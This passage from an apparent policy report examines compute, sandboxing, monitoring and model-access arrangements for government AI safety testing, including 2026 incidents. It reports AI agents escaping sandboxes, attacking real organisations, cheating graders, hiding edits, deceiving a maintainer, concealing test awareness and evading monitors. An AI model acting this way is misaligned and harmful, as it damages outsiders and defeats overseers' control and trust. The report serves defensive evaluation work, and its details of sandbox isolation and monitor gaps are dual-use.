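But in the same document, BriCS says that it expects projects to use their time evenly and that spending a year's allocation in one month "would not be fair to other users". In the example, testing four models in one month would use a third of the institute's yearly GPU-hours. BriCS might allow such a peak, but the rule would clearly discourage an institute from saving its allocation for a crisis.

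No ordinary job can run for more than 24 hours. BriCS won't relax the limit, but it tells users with a strong case to contact whoever awarded their computing time. Longer work has to be split into a chain of jobs that save their progress, and each new job may have to queue. The limit hardly affects a test made up of thousands of short attempts, but it is a problem for testing an agent that works for several days, because the tester has to save the state of the agent's sandbox as well as its conversation, and restore both when the next job starts.

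Researchers may wait longer for an allocation than for a job to start. Alam, who works at BriCS, warned in the 2025 talk that research could go out of date while scientists applied for computing time, and gave "days to weeks" as the target for granting access. Even at that pace, an outside group that applied after hearing of a new model could lose most of a three-week window. An institute with a standing allocation avoids this delay.

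### Constant service and ordinary processors

A team testing agents wants the model to be available all day, like a commercial service. On Isambard-AI, a model server is a job with a time limit. In BriCS's tutorial it runs for four hours. The user then has to start another, look up which node it is running on and give the new address to the testing software. An engineer could automate this, but the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* guarantee no level of performance or availability, so a week of tests could still stop without much warning.

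CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, hosts a service that lets its users send requests to language models without running their own server. BriCS could presumably offer the same for open-weight models, at least for tests that aren't sensitive.

Isambard-AI's CPUs are a bigger obstacle for sandboxes than for models. They are ARM processors, which can't directly run programs built for the Intel and AMD processors in most office computers. GPT-OSS-120B runs well on the machine because its software has an ARM version, but a tester simulating a company network full of ordinary Windows programs would have to emulate an Intel or AMD processor in software, which is slow. Users also can't have full administrator rights, although BriCS lets them act as administrators inside containers, which are isolated packages of software.

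Using Isambard-AI for sandboxes would be wasteful in any case, because BriCS charges every job for at least one GPU, even if it needs only ordinary processors. Replacing the 96-core server that Jing and colleagues used for 200 hours would take two of Isambard-AI's 72-core chips and be charged as 400 GPU-hours, even though the work needs no GPU. It makes more sense to run the sandboxes on ordinary servers elsewhere and connect them to the model. The tester would have to arrange this connection beforehand, because the access terms allow users to exchange data only with locations that the university or UKRI has approved.

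### Rules on security testing

Isambard-AI's rules don't ban red teaming. BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids attempts to undermine the security of its own facilities, and anything illegal under the Computer Misuse Act. That law is mainly about unauthorised access, so an agent that attacks a simulated network with its owner's permission should not break it. Some research on attacks has already taken place there, including a project on Alam's list about how easily criminals could plant a hidden weakness in a model by tampering with its training data.

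The university's access terms come closer to restricting red teaming, because they forbid sending malicious software. A cyber agent may write such software as part of its test, and a cautious administrator could object even if it never left the sandbox. Jisc's *Janet acceptable use policy* (2023), which covers the academic network that connects Isambard-AI to the outside, forbids unauthorised access and the spread of malware but allows an organisation to test the security of its own systems. Jisc asks for warning first so that its staff don't mistake the test for a real attack. Baskerville, another British research supercomputer, forbids security testing without explicit authorisation. An institute would be wise to get written permission before red teaming on either machine.

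Secrecy is a more serious problem than the rules on hacking. The access terms require users to make their results freely available, which would be reckless if the results included instructions for a weapon, and would ruin a set of secret test questions. Users may not do work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest British government classification, and must supply the extra protection needed for more sensitive material within that level. BriCS also lets different users' jobs share a node by default. An institute with an unreleased model would want to request a whole node every time, which may mean a longer wait.

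These are standard terms for research projects, and AISI may well have negotiated others. DSIT has said that it wants the institute's capacity to be in trusted environments, which would be impossible if AISI had to publish everything. An outside red-teaming group with an ordinary award would have to accept the standard terms or ask for exceptions.

Full retraining suits Isambard-AI much better than hosting a model for agents does. It needs 44 nodes (176 chips) with fast connections, can finish well within 24 hours and doesn't require a sandbox or a service that runs constantly. A full day on those nodes would use 4,224 GPU-hours, and few institutes would want to own that many chips for a test they might run once a month. Hosting takes far fewer chips but needs them at short notice and for weeks at a time, so AISI would probably do better to reserve or rent a few dozen chips for hosting, close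 to the servers that run its sandboxes.

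## How sandboxed test environments work and fail

The ordinary servers that carry out an agent's commands take up little of a testing budget, but a test can do damage through them. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI acted against real organisations, and all three had to halt some of their testing. A testing budget therefore has to cover building, checking and monitoring the test environments, as well as the chips that run the models.

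### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester uses Inspect, AISI's free testing software, to check whether an agent can find a string of text hidden on a network of two simulated computers. Inspect loads the task, which consists of the instructions, a description of the machines and the correct answer. It starts a fresh copy of each machine, then sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Inspect's built-in tools include a command line, text editing and web browsing.

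A language model can only write text, so it acts by writing a request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and adds the result to the record of the attempt. It then sends the updated record to the model, which requests its next action, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. Kassianik and colleagues, who ran their hacking tests on Inspect, set it to stop any attempt that exceeded the spending cap and counted those attempts as failures. They didn't tell the agents about the cap.

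At the end, Inspect compares the submitted answer with the correct one, saves a log that testers can read step by step, and deletes the machines so that files left over from one attempt can't help the next. Deletion shouldn't be automatic after an alarm, however, because investigators need the machines if something has gone wrong.

Inspect stays outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for this design, because nothing happens inside the sandbox unless Inspect sends a command. The sandbox doesn't need a connection to the developer's model, and it doesn't have to contain the model's access key or the correct answer. An agent might still try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and AISI is working on protections against that.

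Building such software takes a long time. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. UK AISI quotes the company as saying Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for agents. AISI has helped its American counterpart adopt the sandboxing tools. A new institute can therefore start with working software, but it still has to set up the machines and networks correctly for each test.

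### What a sandbox is made of

Most sandboxes use containers or virtual machines. Containers keep programs separate, but all the containers on a server share the core of one operating system. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so a fault inside it is less likely to expose the server, but it takes more memory. If a container needs 1 gigabyte and a virtual machine needs 4, a server with 256 gigabytes could run at most 256 agents in containers or 64 in virtual machines. An institute would then need four times as many servers to run the same number of agents in virtual machines.

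Inspect supports both containers and virtual machines. Testers can use Docker Compose to run a few containers on one computer, or Kubernetes to manage many containers across a group of servers. For high-risk tests, UK AISI provides a connection to Proxmox, which runs virtual machines.

AISI rates the isolation of tools, host and network separately. Tool isolation limits the actions a model can request, host isolation protects the server that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls what else the sandbox can reach. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the tester's server quite well but gives no protection to other people's servers.

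To isolate the network, testers let the machines in a test connect to each other and block all other connections. The block has to be enforced from outside the sandbox, because an agent may gain permission to change any setting inside it. Many tasks need a website, an email server or a software repository, so testers build simulated versions inside the closed network. A simulated mail server, for example, might accept messages without delivering them. Each attempt should have its own copy of these services, because agents can use a shared one to leave each other messages.

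Agents often look for passwords and access keys, and in a hacking test, finding them may be the goal. Testers should therefore create temporary credentials that work only inside the sandbox and expire when it shuts down. An agent can then score points for stealing a password without gaining access to any outside system.

The remaining parts are a monitor and a stop control. The monitor is a program or a second model that reads the agent's requests and network traffic as they happen. The stop control halts the agent, cuts its connections and preserves the machines. Someone on duty needs the authority to use it straight away, even if that ruins a colleague's experiment.

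### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known cyber range simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. Testers start the agent with a foothold in the network, so the range doesn't measure whether a model could break in from outside. The agent then has to explore the network, move between machines and take full control. AISI divides this task into 32 steps.

The steps are checkpoints on a largely sequential path, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and an agent's score is the number of steps it completes. Agents get credit for partial progress, but when one gets stuck, testers may not learn how it would do on later steps. When Mythos Preview first failed on "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI couldn't conclude that the model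 was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Testers could learn more by starting some attempts beyond the point where the agent got stuck.

Averages can also be misleading because complete attacks pull them up. Without its three complete attacks, Mythos Preview would have averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's 16.

Every attempt needs its own copy of the range, or one agent's changes would affect the next. Suppose each of the 20 machines has four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Ten simultaneous attempts would need 200 virtual machines, 800 cores and 1.6 terabytes of memory, or about nine 96-core servers. At the $5 per server-hour assumed earlier, a 24-hour test would cost $1,080, or $108 per attempt. That is more than the $85 that AISI's figures imply for an attempt by Opus 4.6. Most of the machines would be idle most of the time, so they could share cores. Using three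 servers instead of nine would cut the cost to $36 per attempt. Either way, a range is an exception to the rule that sandbox machines cost very little.

People are probably the larger expense. A range needs security experts to design the attack path, engineers to build the network, and someone to complete the path by hand to prove it works. AISI bought some of this expertise. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a statement in which AISI credits the security company with designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps also sells ready-made ranges and hosts them for customers, so an institute could rent a range without employing its own builders. It would then depend on a contractor's security, which matters a good deal given what happened in 2026.

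Even reusing a range involves repeated work. UK AISI complained in *Inspect Cyber* that teams often rewrote long set-up programs for each new benchmark, and it released an extension to Inspect that standardises the process. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have both benefited from the work on "The Last Ones", which they used for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

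AISI now plans ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intruders on each machine, and real-time incident response. These ranges should be a better guide to attacks on well-defended companies, but they will need more machines and perhaps people to play the defenders.

### Realism against isolation

An agent cut off from the internet can't look up a manual, download a program or send an email as a real attacker can, so a closed test may underestimate what the model could do for a criminal. But with an open connection, the agent can reach people who never agreed to take part. Testers can choose from several settings between these extremes.

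| Network setting | What the agent can use | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Tools that testers installed beforehand | Nobody, unless isolation fails |
| Local copies of software and websites | The same, plus material as it stood when testers copied it | Nobody, unless isolation fails |
| Filtered search | Current public information, through a tool the testers control | Few people, though a query can leak information |
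| Approved addresses only | Live services on a short list | The owners and users of those services |
| Open internet | Almost anything an attacker could use | Anyone online |

Kassianik and colleagues used filtered search for their defensive tasks. They allowed up to five web searches per question, so agents could check current facts, but blocked pages that contained published solutions. The filter protected the test, since an agent that finds the answer online hasn't shown that it can do the work.

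A closed network may also reveal to a model that it is in a test, and the model might then behave better than usual or hide some of its ability. Beaumont (2025), who directs AISI, mentions in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute has experimented with ways to detect deliberate underperformance. But many real company computers have no internet access, so a missing connection is a weak clue by itself. Implausible company names or empty mailboxes might reveal the test sooner.

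The more realistic a test range is, the more its safety depends on isolation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that ranges commonly include realistic details, so a model can't conclude from a convincing target that it has left the simulation. If the isolation of a crude range fails, real systems look different from the simulated ones, and that difference might lead a well-behaved model to stop.

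Most tests can probably do without the open internet. Agents can download tools from local copies, and filtered search will usually provide any current information they need. Neither lets an agent create accounts or write to strangers, but a tester who wants to measure those abilities can simulate the accounts and the strangers. The simulation will be less accurate, but using real strangers would mean experimenting on people who haven't consented.

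### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most damaging failure occurred in OpenAI's internal tests, when agents got around the controls on sandboxes that the company had meant to keep closed, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve attacking software to retrieve a hidden string. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

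The agents' main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test material into a public dataset. Elsewhere, they took over part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

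OpenAI had warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, security staff opened an incident after heavy agent activity brought down a shared internal service. The leaders handling it didn't know about the messages or understand their importance, so OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack the next day.

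The tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. Many agents had already obtained the string they needed by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve these agents' scores.

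OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, quarantined the research model's parameters and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now requires a monitor to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it tests or trains that model with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the test or training run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

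METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they produced a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the warnings in May and the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own cluster, where an independent view of the company's response would have been especially useful.

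### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests and found a simpler failure. Irregular, a security company that had built some of Anthropic's hacking exercises, had left those exercises connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. After reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

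Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four runs it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

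Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first review had missed, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to find a way to abort its task. The company then searched 481 million records of model activity, using a simple scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although Anthropic relied on its own model to judge how serious the records were.

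The later assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behaviour, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from points midway through its attack, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and regrets relying so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

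This makes the Anthropic case more worrying than if someone had only forgotten a network setting. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm, as Anthropic says, but a well-behaved model should also have stopped when it reached real systems. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

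### The British institute's open connection

UK AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so its failure was neither a breakout nor a misunderstanding. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute wanted to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker and let agents download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It made 122 runs with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one.

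In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. The agent created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to real people. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

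Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor estimate of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere. AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, which made them appear impossible to the agents without exceeding the task's limits. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent.

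AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and AISI disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. The institute later worked with GitHub, the platform that hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people involved. It also began discussing an independent review with METR.

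Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the lack of sandboxing and the disabled filters. AISI describes the result as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, in a controlled evaluation. It did learn something important about Mythos 5 and published it quickly. But "controlled" overstates how well the test was contained, since a volunteer maintainer's caution prevented the worst outcome.

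The timing strengthens Willison's criticism. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic responded to that disclosure by stopping and checking its tests. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have applied them here.

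AISI published its account on 4 August. The same day, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester had disclosed attempts by the two companies' models to compromise outside systems.

### What the pauses cost

A failure in one test environment can halt sound tests elsewhere. Anthropic paused its own cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and those run by outside organisations. By 31 August it had allowed outside testing to resume under new rules, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If outside tests stopped on the same day as the company's own, the pause lasted up to 39 days. An institute with three weeks to test a model before release could lose all of that time, however many GPUs it had.

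Secure environments therefore add testing capacity that a count of chips doesn't show. An institute that can run 50 rounds of tests a year would lose almost six of them, or 12 per cent of its capacity, if an incident stopped testing for six weeks. It would be worth spending more on prevention than that figure suggests, because the pause is likely to come when a new model has just shown unexpected abilities.

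### Requirements for a safe test environment

The three organisations have announced similar changes. Anthropic's changes are the most useful for an institute, because it has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. The table adds reporting and liability, with a judgement of whether each measure would have helped.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
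|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Already in place, but failed | Yes | Yes |
| Independent checks before a run | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Explicit scope | Doubtful | Probably for Opus 4.7 | Unknown |
| Live monitoring | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Incident reporting | Yes, if staff had acted in May | Faster discovery only | Only if it led to a review |
| Clear liability | Indirectly at most | Indirectly | Indirectly at most |

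Anthropic's rules block all outside traffic from a sandbox except one connection, to the model's own service, and require the access keys to stay outside the sandbox. Inspect's design can keep even that connection outside. Blocking traffic is cheap and would have prevented both the Anthropic and AISI incidents, but the OpenAI case shows that it isn't enough for models that can find unknown flaws. OpenAI is now adding layers so that no single failure gives an agent access to the internet, though no one can test those layers against undiscovered flaws.

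**Checks before a run.** Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. Someone from outside both teams could have found out in minutes by trying to reach a public website from each machine. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in it, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. This is sensible, but testers would still be checking their own work. OpenAI had tested and validated its own sandbox, which suggests that passing a check is weak evidence that a sandbox will hold against a very capable attacker.

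Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. This would have caught AISI's faulty instructions. For OpenAI, it would have meant removing or closely watching the 198 tasks its models had never solved, 22 per cent of the set. Some of those may be very hard rather than impossible, and very hard tasks help distinguish the best models. An institute could keep the unsolved tasks but isolate them more tightly than the rest.

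Anthropic's instructions didn't say which systems the models could attack, and AISI's didn't forbid using the internet against real people. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a false statement about the environment may lead a model to misread everything it finds there. The evidence that clear instructions help is mixed. Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when researchers added signs that it was unauthorised, but some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they might be exceeding their task and carried on.

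The instructions should also give agents a way to quit. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it couldn't abort its task, and OpenAI's agents rarely abandoned tasks that looked impossible. A tool that ends the attempt and reports a problem would be simple to add, though an agent pursuing a high score may not use it.

**Live monitoring.** OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies tested the monitors on attacks they already knew about, so these results probably overstate how well the monitors would work against new ones. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors also missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the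 environment as simulated. That reasoning can't mislead a monitor that watches network traffic, so an institute should monitor both the model's reasoning and its network traffic.

Monitoring takes computing capacity too. If a 100-million-token attempt contained 3 million tokens of new text, a monitor that read the new text once, at $5 per million tokens, would add $15 to a bill of about $85. One that reread the full record at each step could double the bill. False alarms also cost money. In 200 attempts of 1,000 actions each, a monitor that wrongly flagged one action in 10,000 would raise about 20 false alarms and could cut short a tenth of the attempts.

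The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so tests like these need staff to answer alarms through the night. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people on 37.5-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays or illness. A small institute could share a night rota with a government security centre, or run its riskiest tests only when staff are present and pause them in the evening.

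**Incident reporting.** Warnings at OpenAI in May didn't reach the people in charge of the response in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a plan to centralise its incident response. Reports between organisations matter as much, since OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's discovery. These reports would work better with an agreed response, such as requiring every tester to recheck its network settings within two days of a serious report.

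Liability for sandbox failures is unclear. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good attitude for an engineering review but doesn't settle who would pay if one of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package had belonged to a hospital. The developer trained the model, the contractor built the environment, and together they left the connection open. In AISI's case, a government body chose the settings and private companies supplied the models.

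Criminal law may not settle the question either. The main offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and an accident in which nobody chose the target may not meet that requirement. A contract between developer, contractor and institute can state who configures the network, who checks it, who can stop a run, and who notifies and compensates outsiders. Such a contract might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, because one of them would have had to accept responsibility for the connection in writing. AISI is part of a government department, so taxpayers would presumably cover a successful claim against it. A small contractor might be unable to pay, so an institute that hires one should check the contractor's insurance before the first run.

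## Access to models and secure facilities

An institute can't run GPT-6 Astra on its own GPUs, however many it has, because OpenAI keeps the model's weights (its parameters) on machines that OpenAI controls. What testers can find therefore depends on the access the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to sending prompts and reading the replies.

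### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What testers can examine | Whose chips run the model | Who can see the questions | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, with its safeguards | The developer's or its cloud supplier's | The developer, if it reads its logs | Test questions |
| Pre-release interface | The product before the public gets it, sometimes in several draft versions | The developer's | The developer | Test questions; details of an unreleased model |
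| Interface with safeguards reduced | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | The developer's | The developer | Dangerous answers; a login to an unguarded model |
| Work on the developer's premises | Internals, training records, monitoring systems and the knowledge of staff | The developer's | The developer | Trade secrets that testers carry away |
| Weights in a government facility | Anything about the model itself, including how it responds to retraining | The government's | Only the government | The weights |

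An institute that uses a public interface can test without telling the developer, and it tests the same product that customers use. But the model is already public at that point, so any harm may already have begun. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests can make the results statistically unreliable.

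Pre-release access solves the timing problem if it lasts long enough. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the British institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Even with 20 days of access, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that nobody outside the company has tested.

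Some tests need a model's safeguards on, and others need them off. The British institute's red-teamers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards but several hours for a model of a later generation, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The safeguards have to be on to measure this. They need to be off when testing whether a model knows how to attack a network, because refusals will lower the score, as they apparently did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

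### Looking inside the model

Researchers also classify access by how much of the model's workings a tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sees only the output, which may include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers and the ability to retrain the model on chosen examples. With white-box access, the tester can read and change the model's internal states and control how retraining adjusts the model.

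One useful piece of grey-box information is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer to a given request 2 per cent of the time. A black-box tester who makes the request 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer. A tester who can read the probabilities could see the 2 per cent after one request.

The same numbers can reveal trade secrets. A model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the length of that list, which is part of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access could allow more extensive copying, but they also point out that a developer can offer testers some of these tools through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

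Testers need deeper access most when testing for deception, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing passages where o3 speculated that it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Testers with an ordinary interface can't run this check because they can't edit the model's reasoning.

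Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found internal signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5 per cent of cases where it didn't write this down, compared with 0.8 per cent where it did. Apollo Research therefore wants testers to be able to inspect a model's internal states, retrain it and use versions with reduced safeguards. It also wants outside testers to get the same kind of access as the developer's own testers. Apollo would gain from such a rule, and interpreting a model's internal states is still difficult. But the o3 result is a good reason to distrust black-box tests that find no deception. It matters less for tests of whether a model can find a hidden string, unless the model is deliberately underperforming.

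Some dangers depend on how well a developer supervises the AI agents it uses internally, which an outsider can't judge from access to the public product. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to METR, which had done similar work at Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make them very robust.

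### Two secrets to protect

The weights are the developer's most valuable secret, and those of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier hardware example would fit on a portable disk. A thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards, and the developer could never recover the copy. Developers also want to protect training methods, which testers could remember and pass on to a rival without copying a file.

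The government needs to keep its test questions secret. A question about whether a certain change would make a virus more infectious might tell a criminal which change to try. Questions about nuclear weapons may be classified, and a government can't send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers. Even harmless questions lose their value as a test if the developer sees them, because it could train its next model on the answers, perhaps without meaning to.

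An institute that tests a model on the developer's machines exposes its questions to the developer, and moving the test to government machines exposes the model's weights to the government instead. Contracts can reduce the exposure, for example by forbidding the developer to keep records of the prompts, but the institute then has to trust the developer to comply.

Both testers and developers have had security failures. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters during the Hugging Face incident. Developers and testers can reasonably ask each other to prove that their systems are secure.

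### Classified nuclear testing

The United States has tested a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, for classified nuclear risks. Anthropic began working in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists examined Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where they could ask questions they couldn't have sent over the public interface.

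The partners then developed a safeguard for use outside that environment. It was a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. The classifier let the government turn part of its secret knowledge into a filter for public use without giving the company the secrets themselves. But outsiders can't check the classified part of the work, so they have to rely on statements from the two organisations that did it.

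Developers can also put the weights of commercial models in a government facility. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide one of its reasoning models for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory wanted the model for research rather than safety testing, but the arrangement still weakens any claim that a developer could never let its weights onto a government machine. But a national weapons laboratory has unusually strong security, and a civilian institute shouldn't expect the same offer until it can match that security.

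### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave might protect both secrets at once. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the way between computers, but a computer normally has to decrypt data in its memory to use them, and the machine's administrator can read them there. In confidential computing, the hardware keeps a protected area of memory, the enclave, encrypted while the program runs and decrypts data only inside the processor.

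For an AI test, the developer and the institute would first agree on a program that gives the model the questions, grades the answers and reports the score. The chip loads that program and signs a digital fingerprint of it with a key from the manufacturer. Each side checks the fingerprint to confirm that the chip is running the agreed program. The developer then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the institute releases the key to its encrypted questions. If the model gets 312 of 500 questions right, both sides learn that score, while the questions and weights stay hidden.

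OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. The trial used GPT-2, a 2019 model that can run on a laptop, and public biology questions in place of secret ones. It showed that the steps work together, but not that they would work for a model spread across 16 or more GPUs, where the links between the chips also need protection. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. They expect such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

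A fixed list of questions is the easiest test to run in an enclave. A red-teamer has to read each answer before choosing the next prompt, so the program would have to send the answers out to the institute, and enough answers could help somebody imitate the model. An agent's sandbox would need similar protection if the task was secret. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secrets from several kinds of enclave, so a developer or institute that hosts the server might be able to extract the other's secrets. For now, enclaves seem most suitable for short, automatically graded tests whose questions are too sensitive to show the developer.

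### What the British and American institutes can demand

Neither institute has a general legal right to test a model before release. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and said the agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also depends on developers' co-operation, and the UK government says that its close relationships with developers help them fix weaknesses before release.

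The governments have described these arrangements publicly but don't appear to have published the full terms. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer must provide every model, how much notice it must give, or what happens if it refuses. Co-operation has produced useful tests, but an institute that needs a developer's goodwill to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

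Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if companies are also encouraged to hire outside evaluators. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Classified testing gives government evaluators a fairly clear mission, since a private non-profit can't supply the government's nuclear secrets.

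### Embedded evaluators

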